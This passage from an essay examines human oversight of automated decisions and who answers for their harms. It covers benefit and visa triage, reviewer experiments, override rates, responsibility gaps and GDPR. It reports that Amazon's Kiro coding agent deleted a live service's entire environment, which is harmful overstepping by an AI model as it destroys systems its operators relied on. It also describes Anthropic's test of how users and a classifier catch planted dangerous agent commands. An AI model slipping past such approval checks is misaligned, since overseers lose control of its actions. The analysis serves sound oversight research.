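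Triage is less worrying when the automatic result is the one people want. Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024) describes the rules for ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa. The system issues an authorisation automatically unless its checks against databases and risk profiles produce a "hit", in which case an official decides. Norway's immigration directorate likewise automates only positive decisions on family immigration and citizenship. Under both arrangements a person decides every refusal, but in ETIAS the people who wrote the risk profiles still determine which travellers have to wait for an official's decision.

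Between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined those rated riskier more closely. When campaigners challenged this in court, the department replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But allocation can affect the decision, because officials who examine one application more closely than another will probably find more reasons to refuse it, even if the two applicants are much alike. The department agreed to stop using the tool before the court heard the case.

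A partial remedy that takes little extra work is to send officials a random sample of the cases that triage would have kept from them, as DWP does with low-risk advance requests. The sample shows what kinds of cases the score misses, though it doesn't help most of the people outside it.

### The effort of saying no

The Home Office also uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Training materials mention bail conditions and deportations. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

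An official with doubts about a case can therefore either stop to write an explanation or accept the recommendation and move on to the next case. Counsellors in Polish job centres faced much the same choice, and they rarely changed a profile. The Home Office tool also gives officials longer to change their minds about a rejection than about an acceptance, though wrongly accepting a deportation recommendation seems the more urgent mistake to correct.

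The ICO's decision on one of the information requests quotes the Home Office as saying that a member of staff considers every recommendation and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The department also says that IPIC applies business rules and is not a trained model. There is a decent argument for asking officials to explain rejections, since managers could learn from the explanations where the rules go wrong. But managers would learn more if officials also had to explain a random sample of acceptances, and accepting would then take closer to the same effort as rejecting.

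In its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, Privacy International asked the ICO on 18 August 2025 to act against IPIC and a second tool. Representatives of affected migrants said, in a statement Privacy International published about the complaint, that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons. That would be expected if the software doesn't prompt them for reasons, and it doesn't show whether they had thought about the case.

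Time can matter even more than effort. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked each treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and a doctor could then sign off a batch of denials without opening any patient's file. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. In that time, the doctors could have given five-minute reviews to 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total.

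Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the program only matches codes, uses no AI and helps to pay routine claims faster, and that nobody goes without care because of the check, which comes after treatment. A patient whose claim fails can still be billed. Speed is not a great problem if the list of diagnoses is right and the codes are accurate, but the doctors could hardly have checked either in a second.

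### Three ways to put a person in the loop

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these arrangements using the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the "oracle") and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to stop the machine doesn't count.

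In the table, *x* is the case, *M* is the software and *h* is the person's judgement. The example is a program that plans a car journey.

| Arrangement | Real questions | Result | Planning a journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | None | *M*(*x*), or nothing if the person stops it | The driver accepts or rejects a single route |
| One action at the end | One | *h*(*M*(*x*)) | The driver chooses from several routes |
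| Repeated interaction | More than one, possibly with no fixed limit | Later questions can depend on earlier answers | The driver and the program work out times, stops and type of route together |

Mathematicians would call these a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction. The same approve and decline buttons can fall under different headings, depending on what declining does. If declining only stops the process, the person is monitoring. DWP's official instead takes an action at the end, because approving and declining an advance are different decisions about the claimant.

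Monitoring can fail because a warning comes too late. In March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself, with a driver at the wheel, when it hit and killed a pedestrian. The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision and misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver was looking down and had allegedly been watching a phone, and an attentive driver might well have seen the pedestrian without any warning. But the driver had not had to intervene for the previous 19 minutes, and few people stay alert for long with nothing to do.

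Chiodo and colleagues prefer repeated interaction, because each question reveals something about what the software is doing and so breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. For example, an official might be asked whether an applicant's religion is relevant, and could answer no. But they argue that repeated interaction also makes responsibility harder to attribute, because the official's answers and the software's steps influence one another. When the person acts only once, at the end, their contribution is easy to see, but they may have no idea how the software reached its result. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable.

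That claim seems too strong. Their definitions classify the arrangements, but the trade-off rests on a separate, informal argument about how hard it is to trace causes. An organisation that records every answer could rerun a case with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. This wouldn't work for every system and would be slow with dozens of answers, but it would sometimes identify the step that mattered.

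The formalisation also covers only what people do while a system is in use, so it leaves out human input during training and development, such as writing the questions. In Poland, the counsellors' answers would count as human input, but the ministry's work on the questionnaire would not.

In theory, answering twenty yes-or-no questions is equivalent to making one choice from a list of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, options, but a person can't read a list that long. Twenty questions are manageable, though someone who has answered nineteen may not think hard about the last.

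### Approving an AI agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents face this problem every day. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It traditionally asked for permission before each potentially risky step and could try something else after a refusal, so a session is formally a repeated interaction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

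Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Plans are probably wrong more often than individual commands, or at least more a matter of taste, so the gap doesn't prove that users are careless about commands. It does suggest that the same users will readily say no when the question is about what they want done and isn't asked too often.

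The company also ran a direct test with 1,053 testers, hired through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked just six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937.

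Anthropic used these results to justify letting the classifier, rather than the user, check most commands. The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own code, who might have been more careful. But real mistakes are often harder to spot than a command chosen because it is clearly dangerous. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety checks had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But nobody randomly assigned users to a mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

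### When reviewers catch a wrong score

The Anthropic test measured whether people catch outputs that are wrong by a standard nobody in the test disputed. A doctor does this when she notices that a patient's predicted cost is far too low because a bill is missing. Contesting a category is a different task, as when the doctor objects that the programme should select patients by illness, not cost. Most experiments on reviewers test only whether people catch wrong outputs.

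The best field evidence that people can catch a system's errors comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool shows them a risk score for each report. For a while, a technical fault made it show some miscalculated scores, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how the screeners responded. As Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) recount in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, the screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score shown was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

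This is impressive because the screeners were doing their normal jobs and the mistakes were real. A screener hears what the caller says and can look at the family's records, so she can form her own view of the danger and notice when a score doesn't fit. A Cigna doctor signing a batch of denials had no comparable information.

A second study of the same county (Cheng et al., 2022) found that screeners also reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward for investigation was 9% with the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20% if the tool alone had decided. The screeners were correcting a pattern as well as individual errors, which comes closer to making up for a flaw in the design. But they did so one call at a time, and their corrections didn't change the tool's predictions.

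Other professionals have done something similar. In a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly relied on context the algorithm lacked. The study tested whether people add information, not whether they catch errors or object to the criteria.

The experimental results are less encouraging when reviewers have little independent information. In another test of whether people correct wrong outputs, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had participants monitor predictions in an online task and adjust them if they wished. Participants were less likely to intervene on the least accurate predictions.

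In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust a doubtful prediction more when it comes from an algorithm. Participants made a hypothetical decision about schoolteachers' jobs using a prediction that other evidence suggested might be wrong. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, the researchers did not find that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

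The second experiment found what the researchers call selective adherence, meaning that people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whoever had given it. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, though civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways. All three experiments concerned a doubtful output, and none let participants question whether the school should have been using that kind of prediction.

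Overriding a recommendation does not always correct an error. In Kentucky, a reform gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a defendant's risk score. Albright (2019) found that judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A count of overrides would include these decisions, so it cannot by itself show that oversight is healthy.

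### When the fault is in the design

An accurate risk score can still change decisions in unintended ways. Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to act as officials and decide either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Only some of them saw a risk score. In the pretrial task, the score made people react more strongly to increases in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, it made them more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%.

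This could happen even if every output was correct. An official who grants a loan has to weigh the risk of default against the good the money might do, and the designers had quantified only the risk. The study is therefore relevant to the choice of target, though it tested how that choice affects people and not whether they could object to it. Experienced officials may also be less easily swayed. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2024). But the judges remained lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time.

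A study for the European Commission came closer to testing whether overseers can make up for a biased system. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants followed both systems equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

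As with the American hospital's tool, the fault was in the system's design. Participants could reject recommendations but could not change how the system produced them. The experiment therefore tested whether case-by-case review compensates for a faulty design, and the review mostly didn't.

Wilson and colleagues (2025) found much the same in an American experiment on hiring. Their 528 participants chose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI systems, some of which were biased towards people of a particular race. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants selected people of each race at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. The participants weren't professional recruiters, and a strong, consistent bias is a harder test than the small differences between many real systems.

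### Two scores for the same applicant

Professionals do not always follow the scores they are shown. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. Most applicants no longer had to submit test results, applications were rising, and the university wanted a rough score to help staff decide where to focus. Admissions officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score led automatically to admission or rejection.

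The researchers built two models with the same method and variables, training one on a single year of past admissions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate. Each sorted the 19,545 applicants into ten groups by predicted chance of admission, and 73.2% of applicants were in a different group under one model than under the other. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see.

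Let *Y* be 1 if the university admits an applicant and 0 if it does not. The quantity of interest is the average effect of showing the higher score instead of the lower one:

E[*Y*(higher score) − *Y*(lower score)]

The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be chance. It would be well above zero if officers simply followed the score. Bigger gaps between the two scores did not consistently produce bigger effects. An applicant's prospects apparently did not depend much on which year's data a model had learned from.

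Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4.0% got in when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. The researchers can rule out effects of more than about one percentage point. But because so few people got in, one extra percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, which most applicants would care about.

If the true effect is zero, officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used them but sensibly ignored modest differences. Lee and colleagues say the experiment cannot show which happened, and they warn against treating the result as proof that officers were performing the oversight that policies assume.

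It also did not test whether anyone could catch a wrong output or contest a category. Neither score was known to be wrong, and both models were trained to predict admission under the university's past practice. Their variables included whether an applicant had family ties to the university. If past officers had favoured such applicants too much, both models could have learned to do the same, and swapping one score for the other would not have revealed it.

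### Reading an override rate

Many organisations point to a low override rate as a sign that their system works. Critics point to the same figure as a sign that nobody is checking. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that approvers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they change by mistake. The override rate *r* is then

*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

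Nobody can work out the values of three numbers from one other number. In this invented example, two offices each review 1,000 outputs and have the same override rate.

| | Good system, alert approvers | Poor system, passive approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 18 | 20 |
| Correct outputs changed by mistake | 2 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 4 | 180 |

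A high rate is just as ambiguous. It might come from a bad system and a good approver, or from an approver who, like the Kentucky judges, changes recommendations for bad reasons.

An office can measure how many errors its staff catch by planting some, as Anthropic did. It mixes in cases to which it already knows the answer. If staff catch 90% of the wrong ones and hardly ever change a correct one, an override rate of 2% implies that about 2% of ordinary outputs are wrong. If they catch only 10% of the planted errors, the same override rate implies that about 20% are wrong. These estimates are reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The office must also make sure that a planted refusal never reaches a claimant.

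Another way is to have a second person decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the system's output or the first person's decision. If these blind reviewers reach the system's answer 98% of the time, the low override rate is probably justified. If they reach it only 80% of the time, while approvers who see the output accept 98%, then seeing it is probably swaying the approvers. People also disagree with each other, so the office should give some cases to two blind reviewers to find out how often that happens. The sample should include cases that triage would normally settle without a person. Both methods take staff time, but an office can limit them to a few hundred cases.

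Neither method tests the category, however. Whoever plants an error has to decide what counts as one, and a blind reviewer normally applies the definition in the instructions. Two officials at the National Endowment for the Humanities might have agreed on which grants related "at all" to DEI, but their agreement would not have shown that such a link was a good reason to cancel a grant.

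## Why responsibility becomes hard to place

When a decision harms someone, the reviewer who signed it is rarely the only candidate for blame, partly because someone else wrote the reviewers' instructions. Philosophers usually blame a person only if she had control over what happened and knew the facts that mattered. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) combines these conditions, holding a person responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose between suitable alternatives. Knowledge has to include what she could reasonably have found out, or a careless person could always plead ignorance.

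### One refusal, five excuses

In an invented case, a ministry wants to cut overpayments of housing benefit and buys a scoring tool from a software company. A data scientist at the company has trained the tool to predict which claims officials refused in the past, and one of its variables is how often a claimant's income changes. The manager of a local office sets the cut-off score for flagging claims, which leaves officials ten minutes to check each one. The tool flags a care worker whose shifts vary from week to week. An official notices that her payslips don't match the yearly income she declared, refuses the claim and signs. The care worker was entitled to the money, and without it she loses her flat.

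| | What they controlled | What they knew or could have found out | Whom they can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Whether to buy a tool, and how much it had to save | That any such tool flags some honest people | The vendor, which vouched for the tool, and the office, which made the decision |
| Vendor | What to sell, and what to test first | How often the tool flags people with irregular pay | The ministry, which wrote the specification and accepted the product |
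| Data scientist | The target variable and the other variables | That a past refusal does not prove fraud | The vendor's managers, who set the brief, and the ministry, which supplied the data |
| Manager | The cut-off and the time per claim | That ten minutes is too short for a complicated claim | The ministry, which fixed the budget, and the vendor, which suggested the cut-off |
| Approver | Whether to refuse this claim | What the payslips showed, and that care workers' hours vary | The manager, who allowed ten minutes, and the tool, which flagged the claim |

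Every excuse in the last column is partly true, but together they don't identify who is responsible. The official blames the manager, the manager blames the ministry, and the ministry and the vendor blame each other.

Yet everyone in the table has some control and some knowledge, though not of each other's choices. The data scientist knew that past refusals were a doubtful target, but not that officials would have only ten minutes to catch the tool's mistakes. The manager knew about the ten minutes but not about the problem with the target. The care worker lost her flat because of both problems together, and no one person chose that combination.

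Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. People often respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation, but Thompson thinks both distort what responsibility means. In the care worker's case, blaming the person at the top would mean blaming a minister who may never have heard of the income variable. If the whole organisation were blamed, a data scientist who argued against the variable would be blamed as much as the colleagues who overruled her.

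Thompson prefers to ask about each official separately, whether her actions helped to cause the outcome and whether she acted willingly. On his account, several people can be responsible, each for their own part, though it is hard to find out what those parts were. People often use the phrase "many hands" to suggest instead that nobody is responsible.

Software gives people extra excuses. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit four barriers to accountability that one of them, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, described in 1996. The first is many hands, and the others are developers who dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", people who blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. The official in the table uses the computer as a scapegoat when she points to the tool.

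### Is anyone responsible at all?

Matthias goes further than Thompson, because he thinks that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. Normally, he says, a maker passes control to a user by telling the user what the machine will do. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after delivery, because the maker can no longer say how it will behave.

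Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs him money. The user didn't choose this outcome, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the mistake doesn't show that anyone built it badly. Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over what the machine does to be responsible for it.

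Another of Matthias's examples works less well. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its developers have made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias argues that the programmer isn't to blame for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. That may be right, but the false alarms were predictable. Somebody set a cut-off knowing that some healthy people would be told they had cancer. Matthias calls this the correct choice, and it is defensible, but whoever made it can still be asked to justify the harm.

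Sceptics say much the same about nearly every supposed responsibility gap. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 paper on how people assign blame, Köhler and colleagues argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of cases. A negligent person fails to take reasonable care, and a reckless one knowingly takes an unjustified risk. Either can be at fault without foreseeing exactly who will get hurt. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that whatever looks like a decision by the system follows from objectives, limits and permissions that people chose. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

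If the sceptics are right, responsibility is hard to place for ordinary reasons: investigators don't know who knew what, the documents are missing or secret, and nobody has the authority to make the right people explain themselves.

Those who argue that responsibility gaps exist reply that the outputs of learning systems cannot be predicted, even in principle, unless someone constrains them. They also accept that whether a gap arises depends on the context, and that enough human control can prevent one.

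The care worker's case supports the sceptics. Her tool stopped learning before the ministry bought it, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply. Several people could have predicted that hurried officials would refuse some honest claimants with irregular pay, even though nobody could have predicted that she in particular would lose her flat.

Suppose the tool retrains itself every night on officials' latest decisions, and after three months irregular pay counts twice as much as it did at first. Nobody chose that weight, and the model the vendor tested no longer exists. This case is much closer to the lift. But somebody still decided to let the tool retrain unchecked, and a competent vendor would know that models can drift. The sceptics' answer holds as long as somebody could have foreseen that kind of change and had the means to look for it.

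In a third version, everyone is careful. The vendor tests the tool on people with irregular pay, the manager allows an hour per claim, and the official relies on an employer's record that turns out to be wrong. The care worker loses her flat, and nobody deserves blame. This could also have happened with paper files, and Matthias notes that societies already deal with accidents that are nobody's fault through means such as insurance and taxation.

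There is one difficulty that the sceptics don't remove so easily. Suppose each of the five people was slightly careless, and none did anything worse than most of us do in an ordinary week at work. Five small faults may not add up to an amount of blame that seems to match the loss of a home. I suspect—

any of the five might say—that one of the others did worse. Some of the feeling that blame has gone missing probably comes from this mismatch, which can arise in any large organisation, with or without machine learning.

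### When the nearest person takes the blame

Even if somebody is usually responsible, the public may blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest human, takes the blame for something he or she barely controlled, and this protects the technology's reputation.

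One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots and switched off some of the plane's usual protections. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Neither pilot could tell from his control stick what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

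The official report on the crash of Air France Flight 447 named training, crew communication and the plane's feedback to the pilots among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Before the crash, Airbus knew that the airspeed sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under these rules a failed handover can only be attributed to the pilot.

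Elish argues that the pilots received blame out of proportion to the control they had, though she doesn't claim they were blameless. She accepts that they should have had the time and knowledge to recover, and that automation has made flying much safer overall.

Within days of the 2018 Uber crash, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault. Investigators later reported that when Uber's software was driving, it disabled the car's own safety features, which would probably have braked in time.

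Medsker and Virmani see a crumple zone in an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, was supposed to fix a fault in a live service. It deleted the service's whole environment to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Narrower permissions would have prevented the failure, so Medsker and Virmani go too far when they reply that no human could have prevented it. But somebody had also decided to let the agent act without asking, and nobody had extended the company's two-person approval rule from human engineers to agents.

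Elish gives a counterexample that matters for office decisions. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The technicians who operated it mostly escaped blame, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The harm came to light slowly, so by the time newspapers reported it, months of inquiry had already pointed to the software. Elish concludes that crumple zones, where operators take the blame for a system's failure, tend to form straight after a sudden, well-publicised accident.

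Wrongful benefit decisions usually come to light slowly. In the Dutch and Polish cases, the people behind the design stayed out of view for years, which seems to have been a bigger problem than front-line staff being blamed. But these cases reached a court or an inquiry, and an office that quietly disciplines an official for one bad refusal leaves much less evidence.

### How the person who chose stays hidden

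Rubel, Castro and Pham describe in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* how someone can deliberately hide their role in a decision. In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it. She appoints a committee of people she knows will abolish it, then tells everyone that the committee decided.

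By their definition, a person launders her agency when:

1. she is morally responsible for some matter;
2. she makes sure that something else (a process, a person or an organisation) helps to bring about the result;
3. she presents it, openly or by implication, as neutral, relevant or reliable;
4. this obscures her own part in causing the result; and
5. she therefore fails to account properly for what happened.

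The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head appoints a committee because she believes colleagues should decide such things together, she only has to explain the appointment, even if she can guess how they will vote.

Rubel and colleagues' main public-sector example is the school district of Houston, Texas, which from 2012 used a company's software to estimate how much each teacher contributed to pupils' progress in annual tests. In the first three years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers the software rated ineffective lost their jobs. The district defended the software by saying it measured pupils' progress reliably. But pupils' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, and American statisticians had warned that teacher rankings based on such scores are unstable. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district laundered its agency.

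A defender of the district could argue that this case is weaker than the department head's because nobody doubted who was firing the teachers. The district had obscured its reason for the firings more than its role in them. It told teachers they were ineffective, but all it had was a doubtful estimate based on their pupils' tests.

Rubel and colleagues mostly discuss people who hide behind machines, but their second condition also allows the go-between to be a person. A ministry that answers every complaint by saying a trained official made the final decision may be laundering its agency through the official. The Polish ministry came close to this with its counsellors, and the judge in the humanities grants case saw the chairman's signature in much the same way.

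Appealing to a responsibility gap can also obscure who is responsible. Suppose a toy company sells a robot that learns to move around a house, without fully testing whether it could knock over a small child. If the company responds to an injury by saying that nobody can predict a learning machine, it draws attention away from its decision to sell the toy before fully testing it. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether true gaps exist, but they think claiming one can be a way to launder agency.

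An organisation can hide responsibility without meaning to. Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) reproduces the publisher's summary of a book by Davies, an economist, about "accountability sinks". An organisation creates one when it hands decisions to a rule book or standard procedures, and nobody can then find the source of a mistake. A passenger who loses her seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the person at the desk, who didn't make the policy and can't change it. New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024) describes the result as organisations that follow their process against all logic.

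Houston's software had the same fault. The district told teachers that it could not correct one teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change other teachers' scores. A teacher could therefore find a real error and still be unable to get it corrected, even if nobody intended this.

The five diagnoses often appear together, but they differ on who is responsible. Each would fit the care worker's case if certain other things were true.

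| Diagnosis | What would have to be true in her case | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several people each contributed something to the refusal | Several people, each in part |
| Responsibility gap | The tool changed after delivery in a way that nobody could have foreseen or checked | Nobody |
| Moral crumple zone | The office or the press blames the official for all of it | The designers and managers too, but the official takes their share of the blame |
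| Agency laundering | The ministry cites the tool or the official's signature to avoid explaining its savings target | The ministry, which is hiding |
| Accountability sink | She can complain only to people who cannot change the tool or the rules | Whoever set up the procedure, whom she cannot find or reach |

The remedies differ too. If nobody is responsible, people can at most compensate her and perhaps stop using the tool, but if the ministry is hiding its responsibility, she needs its documents.

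### What an approver can fairly answer for

Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability: people can be accountable for a decision to exactly the extent that they can change it. By this rule, the official in the table is accountable for refusing the claim but not for the target variable or the cut-off.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They proposed the four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). DWP's official met these conditions for the claim but only in part for the model. An overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if her stop button doesn't work or her workplace ignores whatever she does. Epistemic access doesn't require perfect knowledge. She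 may lack self-control if she is exhausted or her job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.

Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three are also what makes a person morally responsible, which gives them a short formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

Suppose a racist official overrules an admissions system whenever it ranks a Black applicant highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, so he is fully responsible for what he does, but his oversight is worthless because he has the wrong aims.

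Under the formula, an office that takes away its reviewers' time or information makes them less effective and therefore less responsible for what they miss. It cannot then fairly blame them as if they had been given enough of both. In the care worker's case, the official could have approved the claim, and could have guessed that the worker's hours varied. The official is partly to blame for not asking, though ten minutes gave her little chance to find out. Sterz and colleagues also allow responsibility to be shared, so the manager's blame for allowing only ten minutes doesn't cancel the official's.

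Both accounts have a weakness if we look only at the moment of decision. When people answer only for what they can change and what they know, they benefit from limiting both their control and their knowledge. A manager could remove the override button, or never ask for a test on people with irregular pay, and then truthfully say he could do nothing.

Tracing assigns responsibility for an outcome to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) apply this idea to chains of people and machines, in a debate that began with autonomous weapons. They set two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who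 design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

Under tracing, the manager who made himself powerless is still responsible, because he had a choice when he removed the button. The official is also partly responsible for the later mistakes if she knew from her first week that ten minutes was too short and never said so, unless she had good reason to think nobody would listen.

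"At least one human" is a weak requirement, however. The person must understand what the system can do and its likely effects, which rules out an approver who knows nothing about it. But an organisation could train one official, name her in its documents and leave everyone else out. Tracking doesn't guarantee a good result either. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad aims, and that the reasons it responds to may be those of designers or policy-makers instead of the person operating it.

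### Whom people actually blame

These theories are about who deserves blame, while *In the loop, out of sync* reports two online experiments, with 780 participants in total, on whom ordinary people hold responsible. All participants read about a hospital whose AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency. The system misclassified a patient, who died a preventable death. Participants then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

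The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. In one version the system needed her authorisation (she was "in the loop"), in another she stepped in only when necessary ("on the loop"), and in a third the system ran without her ("out of the loop"). Ratings of the AI system were about the same in all three. Ratings of the nurse hardly differed between the first two versions, although scholars and regulators put a lot of weight on that distinction. In both, her ratings differed by more than 1.39 standard deviations from those in the out-of-the-loop version. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed when she was out of the loop, by more than 0.73 standard deviations.

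The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but there was no sign that their rating of the nurse changed. So they could hold the designers more responsible without blaming the nurse less.

The effect on the designers was modest, though the researchers call it pronounced. Whether the system met the two conditions accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board, after allowing for the nurse's role. The vignettes also named all four candidates, whereas someone who reads about a real mistake may hear only about the nurse. If these results carry over to benefit offices, publishing the design choices would increase blame for the people who made them, but the official who signed the refusal might be blamed as much as before.

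## When the law counts a sign-off as a human decision

For years, organisations in Europe had reason to think that data protection law depended on whether a person was involved, and hardly at all on how they were involved. The participants' ratings of the nurse followed the same pattern.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that meet all of these conditions:

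1. There is a decision about a person.
2. It rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate people or predict what they will do).
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly serious way.

An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. They also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

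The word "solely" gave organisations a reason to add a human sign-off. A bank can hardly argue that refusing a mortgage is trivial, but it can easily add an employee to the end of the process. If the employee's approval counts as a human decision, the restriction and these extra rights no longer apply, though the rest of the GDPR does. The Dutch data protection authority read the rule this way when it examined the childcare benefits model.

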